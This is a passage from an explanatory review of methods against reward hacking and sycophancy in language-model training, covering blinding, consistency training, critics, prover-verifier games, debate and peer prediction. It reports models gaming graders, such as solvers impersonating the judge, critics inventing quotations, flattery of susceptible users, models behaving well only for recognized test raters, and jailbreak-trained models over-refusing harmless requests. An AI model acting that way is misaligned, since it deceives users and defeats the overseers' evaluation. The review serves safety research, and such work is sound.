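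*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* used three leading models from different companies as held-out judges. Each time the training grader newly counted a criterion as met, the researchers checked whether all three judges rejected it. With GPT-4o-mini as the training grader, the share that all three rejected rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With a stronger grader, gpt-oss-120b, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

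The held-out judges missed a different problem because they used the same criteria as the training grader, and changing the judges can't reveal a bias that comes from shared criteria. Judges who scored answers against the criteria preferred the model trained with the stronger grader to the original model, while judges who saw no criteria preferred the original. The trained model's answers had become more complete, which the criteria rewarded, but less accurate, concise and relevant.

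Judges with different instructions can also share a weakness, as when GPT-4.1 was fooled by policies that Liu and colleagues' model invented. So although held-out judges are good at exposing one evaluator's quirks, their approval doesn't prove that an answer is good.

### Randomly assigned pollution auditors

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested random assignment of human evaluators. Industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that 29% of audits under this system falsely reported that a reading was within the legal limit. Many false readings were just below the limit, presumably because they would attract less attention.

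Over two years, the researchers changed the system for half of 473 plants in four ways:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, so auditors no longer depended on the plants for money.
- They sent a technical agency to repeat a random 20% of the measurements without warning.
- In the second year, they tied auditors' pay to their accuracy.

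Auditors became 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest people.

The experiment made the four changes together, so its results don't show how much random assignment contributed. Rotation alone had probably not been enough, because false reports were common before the experiment even though the rules already barred an audit firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row.

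The plants had influenced auditors by choosing and paying them, but a model cannot choose or pay its raters. The plants also knew who their auditors were, so the experiment did not test blinding. The repeat measurements apply more directly to AI. A developer could have a second rater check a random fifth of a model's scored answers and pay the original raters for accuracy.

### Hiding the user's opinion

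In a chat, the rater is often the user, so blinding the model means hiding clues about the person it is answering. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute tested whether rewriting the user's message would hide these clues. They wrote 40 questions on debatable topics, such as whether al dente pasta is better than soft pasta, and turned each into ten claims that varied in certainty, in who held the view and in whether they affirmed or denied it. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered all 440 messages.

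Sycophancy scores were 24 percentage points higher for claims than for questions, and among claims they rose with the user's certainty. The researchers then compared ways of reducing sycophancy. The table shows their estimates on a statistical scale where lower numbers mean less sycophancy.

| Treatment of the user's claim | Estimated sycophancy |
|---|---|
| None | 1.13 |
| Instruction not to be sycophantic | 0.51 |
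| The answering model rewrites the claim as a question first | 0.16 |
| A separate model rewrites it, and the answering model sees only the question | −0.55 |

Only the last method is real blinding, because the answering model never sees that the user made a claim. It was also the most effective. The study applied these methods while the models were answering, not during training. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also did the scoring, and because the questions had no clear answers, the study can't show whether the models became more accurate.

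Hiding who holds the opinion helped less than the plain instruction. Changing "I believe" to "the user believes" lowered the estimate for such claims from 1.42 to 1.19, while the instruction lowered it to 0.73. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) found a substantial reduction when it made a similar change, from "I believe" to "They believe," to wrong opinions. It also found that models agreed with wrong opinions regardless of the expertise the user claimed. If that holds, removing users' names and credentials but leaving their opinions in the prompt would accomplish little.

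Rewriting works for a one-sentence claim but is much harder for an essay. A writer's nervousness may show in every paragraph, and a model can infer traits the writer never states. Removing all those clues might also remove what the writer wanted feedback on.

### Training a model to ignore the cues

Consistency training leaves the cues in the prompt but teaches the model to respond as if they weren't there. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, tested two versions of it at Google DeepMind. Both start with pairs of prompts. The two prompts in a pair ask the same multiple-choice question, but one adds that the user likes a particular wrong answer.

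In the first version, the model answers the plain question, and the developers then train it to give the same answer, word for word, when the prompt includes the opinion. In the second, they train it to reduce the average squared distance between its activations on the two prompts, measured over the text the prompts share. Neither version requires anyone to write a correct answer.

The two versions reduced sycophancy about equally well across four of Google's open Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Before training, the smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, avoided the user's wrong answer 49% of the time, and the activation version raised this to 64%. Copying the activations from the plain question while the model read the other prompt raised it to 86%, so the training captured less than half of the possible benefit. Training on the model's answers did not reduce accuracy on ordinary questions and slightly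 improved it for two of the models.

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) has since compared four such methods on five models. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) uses a teacher model that is given the prompt without the cue to train a student model that is given the prompt with it.

Consistency training teaches a model to respond as it would if a cue, such as a writer's apologetic tone, were missing. This should work well against targeted approval-seeking, since a model that criticizes a confident writer's essay honestly will learn to criticize an apologetic writer's essay in the same way. It should work badly against blanket approval-seeking, because a model that praises everyone's essays will learn nothing new from matching the response it gives without the cue.

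The method also covers only cues that developers think of. Its pairs of prompts are essentially contrast tests, so a model that has practiced ignoring apologies will pass a test that adds an apology, even if it still flatters writers who mention that they are lonely. Developers who use consistency training therefore need to leave some cues out of the training and test those separately.

### Hiding persuasive features from the evaluator

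Blinding can also protect the evaluator by removing features that impress raters without improving the answer. For example, a developer might delete the opening compliment from a model's comments on an essay before a rater sees them. The compliment could then not raise the rating, whatever the model knew about the rater.

Researchers can train a model to ignore a feature without deleting it, and have mostly tried this with reward models. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) takes two answers to one question, pairs both with an unrelated question, and labels them a tie. If only one answer has bullet points, the reward model learns not to reward bullet points when the content is irrelevant.

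*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) separates a reward model's representation into a part that should affect the score and a part that shouldn't. It reports that this makes the reward model less sensitive to sycophantic bias, an effect close to that of hiding the user's opinion. On mathematical problems, the new model gave short and long answers nearly the same scores, with a standard deviation of 0.03 across length groups. The ordinary reward models scored longer answers considerably lower, so length bias doesn't always favor long answers.

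The form of answers, such as their length, deserves attention because models easily carry a learned preference for it over to new questions. When a grader in Yue and Vance's experiments rewarded long answers, the models gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. Disregarding form also has a drawback, because changes in form can accompany corrected answers. One judge led a Llama model to write in full sentences, at about twice the previous length, and the model correctly answered a third of the questions it had previously got wrong in one set.

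Removing compliments and bullet points would not have protected the readers in Wen and colleagues' disputed experiment, where a trained model invented evidence for wrong answers. The persuasive part was the argument, which a rater has to read to judge the answer. A filter also can't remove subtle flattery such as leaving out the most serious criticism of an essay, because there is no sentence to delete.

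### The cost to useful personalization

Keeping a model from considering who is asking can make its answers worse. A beginner and an expert who ask the same tax question may need different explanations, but a model that has learned to ignore who is asking may give them the same one. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that their models might learn to ignore too much, and did not test whether the models still adapted to users in helpful ways.

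Their tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, give the nearest estimate of how much helpfulness is lost. They trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to refuse a harmful request regardless of the story around it. Training on answers cut the success rate of jailbreaks to 5.7% on average, but the model then answered only 75.5% of harmless requests that looked harmful. The activation version answered 88.3% of those requests, but 38.1% of the jailbreaks still succeeded. The researchers left out the examples that developers normally add to prevent needless refusals, so the loss might be smaller in practice. The results still show that a model trained to disregard misleading context can become less helpful when the context is innocent.

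How much personalization to give up depends on which part of the answer should stay the same. A user's opinion shouldn't change the model's answer to a quiz question. A writer's nervousness shouldn't change which faults the model reports in an essay, but it might reasonably change how gently the model describes them. Training a model to repeat its original answer word for word discourages both changes. It might be better to train the model to report the same faults but let the wording vary, though this would require a reliable way to compare lists of faults.

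### Telling the model about its evaluator

Harris and colleagues propose the opposite of blinding. Their method, evaluation-conditioned training, adds a description of the evaluator to each training prompt. When people later use the model, the prompt describes an ideal evaluator instead. Ideally, the model will have learned which of its habits only served the flawed evaluators from training, and will drop them.

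In their first experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on answers to political questions that another model had written from four viewpoints, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. They trained one version with labels naming the viewpoint, one without labels, and one with labels in random order. They then gave the version trained with viewpoint labels a new label, "unbiased," and tested whether it treated opposing sides of an issue equally well.

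| Version | Pairs of answers that treated both sides equally well |
|---|---|
| Correct labels | 64.8% |
| No labels | 49.8% |
| Shuffled labels | 49.4% |
| Original model, without the biased training | 82.0% |

The labels restored a little less than half of the even-handedness that the biased training had removed. The shuffled labels rule out the extra text alone as the explanation. The scores came from a model closely related to the one that wrote the training answers, so Harris and colleagues treat them as evidence more of the effect's direction than of its size.

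In their second experiment, which used one-digit additions, labels for the evaluator's suggestibility cut the endorsement of wrong answers from 47.9% to 21.6%. With shuffled labels, the rate was 47.6%. Three of the nine runs failed. If those three stayed near the original model's rate of 47.4%, the other six averaged roughly 10%, which would mean the method worked very well in some runs and hardly at all in others.

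The rewards explain much of this result. Averaged over all the evaluators, endorsing a wrong answer earned 1 point, the same as correcting it. Like the model that can't tell its four raters apart, the model without a label therefore couldn't earn more by favoring either response, and its rate of endorsement barely changed. Blinding removed the reward for becoming more sycophantic but didn't reduce the model's existing sycophancy.

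The model learns targeted approval-seeking from correct labels, so the method relies on a label to switch that behavior off. This makes sense only if the label influences the model more than any other clue about who is judging it.

Harris and colleagues discuss two objections. The first is that developers may describe their evaluators inaccurately, and the model would then learn from the errors in the description. Harris and colleagues reply that describing how you evaluate is easier than evaluating well. The second objection is that a model might not believe in an ideal evaluator, because its training never included one. They expect models to take the label at least somewhat seriously, since it is often the most convenient information available, but they are unsure. A model with good theory of mind would be better at working out who is really scoring it, so it might also be harder to convince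 with a label.

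## Tests of adversarial raters and of help for raters

Rotation and blinding change who scores an answer and what the model knows about them. Developers can also change how raters score answers. An adversarial rater looks for flaws or sets traps instead of reacting as an ordinary user would. For example, a rater might pose as an insecure writer and give low scores to flattery. A critic, usually another model, might point out errors to the rater before scoring, or an opponent might argue against the answer in front of the rater. All three methods are meant to make misleading a rater less likely to earn a high score, which would weaken the reward link. Critics could also help people notice errors they now miss.

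### Critics that find errors for the rater

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model OpenAI built to review computer code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written, then ranked several critiques of each altered program. OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings and used that model to train CriticGPT, much as it trains its chatbots.

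CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the same code, although the contractors typically had five years of experience with the programming language and spent about fifty minutes on each program. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The model also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had marked as flawless. It sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist, but contractors working with it reported fewer of these than it did alone and caught about as many real bugs.

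A rater can usually confirm a bug once somebody points it out. Raters might likewise be able to confirm some flattery, such as comments that leave out an essay's worst problem, but McAleese's team did not test this.

### Making answers easier to check

Another approach trains the model to write answers that a weaker evaluator can check. In Kirchner, Chen and colleagues' *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), a large "prover" solved school math problems and a smaller "verifier" scored the solutions. Each round of training had two steps:

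1. The verifier practiced telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, using solutions from earlier provers.
2. The prover received one of two roles at random. In the "helpful" role it earned reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role for wrong solutions that convinced it.

The verifiers became harder to fool. The researchers trained new sneaky provers to attack a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's computing power, and after the first round none found a way to fool it within the 8,000 training steps allowed. People given 45 seconds per solution became better at judging the helpful prover's work. They became worse at judging the sneaky prover's, although that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

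A verifier with only a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power was too weak for the method to work, and one as large as the prover did not become more robust either. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a sneaky prover can more easily simulate the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it. If they are right, the prover's insight into the verifier kept training from making the verifier more robust, but they could not rule out badly chosen training settings as the cause.

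The helpful prover was less accurate than a model trained only to get the right answer. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) avoided this loss of accuracy by having one model solve the problem and a second model rewrite the solution to be easier to check. The paper leaves tests with people to future work.

### Debate in front of a weaker judge

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training models to debate each other in front of a judge. They hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than to refute. *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes early experiments in which the debaters had read a short story of 5,000 to 8,000 words and could show verified quotations to a judge who hadn't read it. For comparison, other judges heard from a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Researchers call this setup consultancy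 and use it as a stand-in for ordinary feedback training.

Debate beat consultancy in some of these experiments, but the advantage shrank when judges could read the story themselves, so part of the benefit probably came from the quotations. Earlier attempts to train models to debate had not made judges significantly more accurate, but *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported a significant improvement.

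In newer work, the judge sees all the evidence but is weaker than the debaters. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong model solve programming problems or visual puzzles, and a critic agree or disagree with each answer. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. Compared with consultancy, the critic helped the judge in three of five pairings of models.

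In one of those pairings, the critic, Gemini 3.1 Pro, could solve 62.5% of the puzzles, and the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, only 12.5%. The critic raised the judge's score by 14 points, on a 100-point measure that gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong answers. In the two pairings that did not benefit, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge tended to summarize the critic's objections instead of checking them. A single critique provided almost all the benefit. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a follow-up, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), also found that the judge must be above some minimum level of ability.

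### Training against an opponent

Elasky's team did not train the debaters in their experiments, but training gives a model many chances to find a judge's weaknesses. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran the best test of this so far in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash to play both solver and critic on math problems. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which was not updated during training. For example, if the judge accepted a solution in six of eight votes, the solver earned a reward of 0.75 and the critic earned 0.25.

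| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge who also reads a critique | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge and the answer key. More usefully, accuracy with the critic stayed near its peak as training continued. With the judge alone, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising, so a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

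Without a critic, the solver learned to add text impersonating the judge or a critic, and about 90% of its solutions contained such text by the time training was 30% complete. Meanwhile, the judge's reviews shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. The solver did not learn to add this text when it had a critic as an opponent.

But the critic can exploit the judge too. In early runs it wrote very long critiques and won almost every time, so the researchers limited its critiques to between 50 and 150 words. When they weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and shortening its replies, the critic invented quotations and made false accusations in bold capitals. Letting the solver answer the critique made up for much of the judge's weakness. Kenton and colleagues also tried rewarding a critic for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, but it learned only slowly,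 so knowing the truth evidently doesn't make it easy to persuade a weak judge.

This is good evidence that an opponent can reduce the gaming of a judge, but the gap in ability was modest, since the judge could solve about 67% of the problems by itself. The experiment also covered only math, and Kenton and colleagues warn that a judge may find it much harder to tell flattery from sound reasoning on questions without a definite answer.

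### Human judges

Debate has also helped people. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments. About half of them started with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% to 48.8%). The debate group started lower and so had more room to improve, but it also finished higher.

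Debate had mixed results with AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. A format that helps people may therefore not help an automated grader.

An opposing debater doesn't remove judges' biases either. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), some debaters used arguments that exploited a known bias. Judges who explained their decisions in writing sided with such a debater in 121 of 196 trials, or 62%. No type of reasoning they described protected them.

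### Debaters that know who is judging

Carro's team did not tell the debaters what each person believed, so the debaters could not tailor their arguments to those beliefs. An earlier experiment by many of the same researchers, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), comes closer to testing this. The researchers asked four models for their views on 145 moral and other subjective questions, then had each model choose a side to defend before a judge who seemed likely to disagree with it. For example, a model that put duty above retribution might face a judge described as vindictive and fond of vigilante justice.

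All four models often switched to the side the judge seemed to favor, and switched much less when they had no description of the judge. Expecting an opponent did not reliably prevent the switching. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched less often when they expected an opponent than when they expected to be the only adviser, but o3 and GPT-4o switched more often.

Choosing the judge's side is a sensible way to win a debate, so the experiment doesn't show that these models would do the same when a user wants honest advice. It also can't show whether the tactic works, because the model that judged the debates had instructions to be objective and never played the character. The tactic may even make the models less persuasive, since they argued more persuasively for their original views.

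### Showing raters the consequences

A rater who scores advice immediately has to guess how well it will turn out, and a model can influence that guess. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed raters a simulated outcome before they rated the advice. Their chatbots advised shoppers who couldn't see a product's features. A simulated shopper chose a product, learned whether it met the shopper's needs, and then rated the advice. The outcome depended on the product, not on the chatbot's description of it, so the chatbot could no longer get a better rating by making the shopper optimistic with a false promise.

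The researchers then had 200 people use either a chatbot trained this way or one trained on immediate ratings. In the table's third measure, buying the wrong product counts as −1, buying nothing as 0, and buying the right product as up to 1, depending on its price.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings given after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
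| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the shopper (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Shoppers who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

In the test in the first row, people rated the two chatbots about equally until they learned what they had bought, so their immediate ratings gave almost no sign that one chatbot was misleading them.

The benefit carried over only slightly to a sycophancy benchmark, where lower scores are better. The original model scored 68.5%, the model trained on immediate ratings 70.0%, and the model trained on later ratings 66.7%. Liang and colleagues did not test whether their method stops a model from targeting susceptible users. It might work for the insecure essay writer, who could see a simulated grade before rating the comments. It would be harder to apply to someone who wants to hear they were right in a quarrel, since the consequences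 may be slow to appear and open to interpretation.

### Scoring answers by what they predict

Peer prediction removes the judge's opinion from the score. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, had several models answer the same question. A small model, called the expert, then estimated how likely one model's answer was, both before and after reading another's. If A is the answer being scored and B is the answer being predicted, A earns

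score = log P(B given A) − log P(B)

Suppose the expert thinks there is a 25% chance that the second model will give a particular answer. If reading the first model's answer raises the estimate to 50%, the first model earns ln(0.50/0.25) = 0.69. If a misleading answer lowers the estimate to 10%, the first model earns ln(0.10/0.25) = −0.92. The expert doesn't need to know which answer is true.

Qiu and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters to give deceptive answers, then retrained it using peer-prediction scores from an expert model with only 0.135 billion parameters. This restored most of the lost accuracy and worked better than retraining on the verdicts of an ordinary AI judge with 7 billion parameters. In a separate test, ordinary judges did worse than guessing at identifying deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction did well even when the models were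 over 100 times larger than the expert. This makes peer prediction the most promising of these methods for very large gaps in ability.

They also proved that if the pool of models and experts is large and varied enough, no model can gain much by being dishonest when the others are honest, so lies aimed at particular individuals stop being worthwhile. This result about targeting is theoretical, because the dishonest models in the experiments were instructed to deceive on every question.

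The theorem doesn't cover models that mislead together. If every model in the pool praised nervous writers, an expert that had learned this would already predict the praise, so praising would score about 0. An honest criticism could lead the expert to assign less probability to the others' praise, and so score below 0. Models that learned the same flattery from similar training data could therefore keep flattering without coordinating.

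### Raters who pose as susceptible

Researchers have tested critics, prover-verifier games and debate training against ordinary errors, such as bugs and wrong answers to math problems. They have tested hindsight against misleading sales advice and peer prediction against general deception. Posing as a susceptible rater is aimed directly at targeted approval-seeking, but no published experiment seems to have trained a model this way.

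A developer could write requests that sound like an insecure writer's, including apologies, and have a rater give low scores to any replies that contain flattery. Training on these scores would then make the model less likely to flatter writers who seem insecure.

The closest test is a version of the filter that Williams and colleagues used on their chatbots. They kept the conversations that GPT-4o-mini judged harmful and trained on those replies as if users had given them a thumbs-down. Encouraging a susceptible patient's bad habit therefore counted against the model, as it would with a posed rater. This did not clearly work better than discarding the conversations, and combining it with a stricter filter did not produce the sum of their separate benefits. In therapy conversations, the filters removed much of the harmful behavior from the training data, but models could still learn to be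 harmful from the borderline replies that remained. A posed rater who penalizes only obvious flattery would probably have the same problem.

Test messages written as if from real users can already help measure sycophancy. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) sent Gemini models messages that sought praise for the user's intelligence or abilities. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 4.15 for sycophancy, where scores above 4 count as severe, and the small Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite averaged 2.41. The messages did elicit flattery, but the audit can't show whether real users would have received more of it.

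### Telling a posed user from a real one

The main objection to posed raters is that a capable model could recognize them, behave honestly with them and keep flattering everyone else. Leading models often recognize tests, and the model trained by Khursheed and colleagues learned to treat users who claimed to be graders completely differently from other users.

McAleese and colleagues trained models of different sizes to tell whether contractors had inserted a bug into a program, a rare measurement of how model size affects the recognition of planted material. Small models struggled, but accuracy improved steadily with size. The study tested inserted bugs rather than fake users, but the result suggests that traps will have to become more realistic as models improve.

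The penalty needed to deter flattery depends heavily on how well the model recognizes posed users. As in the earlier example, suppose that flattering a real susceptible user gains 0.4 points. If 10% of the users who seem susceptible are posed, and the model can't tell which, flattery gains an average of 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 points from real users and loses a tenth of the penalty on posed ones. The penalty must therefore exceed 3.6 points to make flattery unprofitable. The table shows the penalty needed in other cases. In the last two columns, the model also mistakes 10% of real users for posed ones, and it flatters only users it thinks are real.

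| Share of susceptible-looking users who are posed | Model can't tell | Model recognizes 50% of posed users | Model recognizes 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.6 | 6.5 | 32.4 |
| 30% | 0.9 | 1.7 | 8.4 |

A penalty of 32 points is impossible if raters score answers from 1 to 10. Some training methods would also shrink a large penalty, because they divide scores by the standard deviation of the scores for the same prompt. Developers would do better to use more posed users or make them more realistic, for example by basing them on real conversations. Mixing them in at random also helps, since a model could otherwise learn when to expect them.

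A check made after the model has answered is harder for the model to recognize. To look for flattery, a developer could have a second rater review a random sample of real conversations, much like the repeat measurements in the Gujarat pollution study. Nothing in the prompt would reveal which conversations the second rater will see, so a model couldn't behave well only when checked. If the second rater checks 20% of conversations and recognizes half the flattery in them, the penalty has to be over 0.4/(0.2 × 0.5) = 4 points to outweigh a 0.4-point gain from flattery. A critic that helped the rater recognize 80% of the flattery would lower that to 2.5 points.
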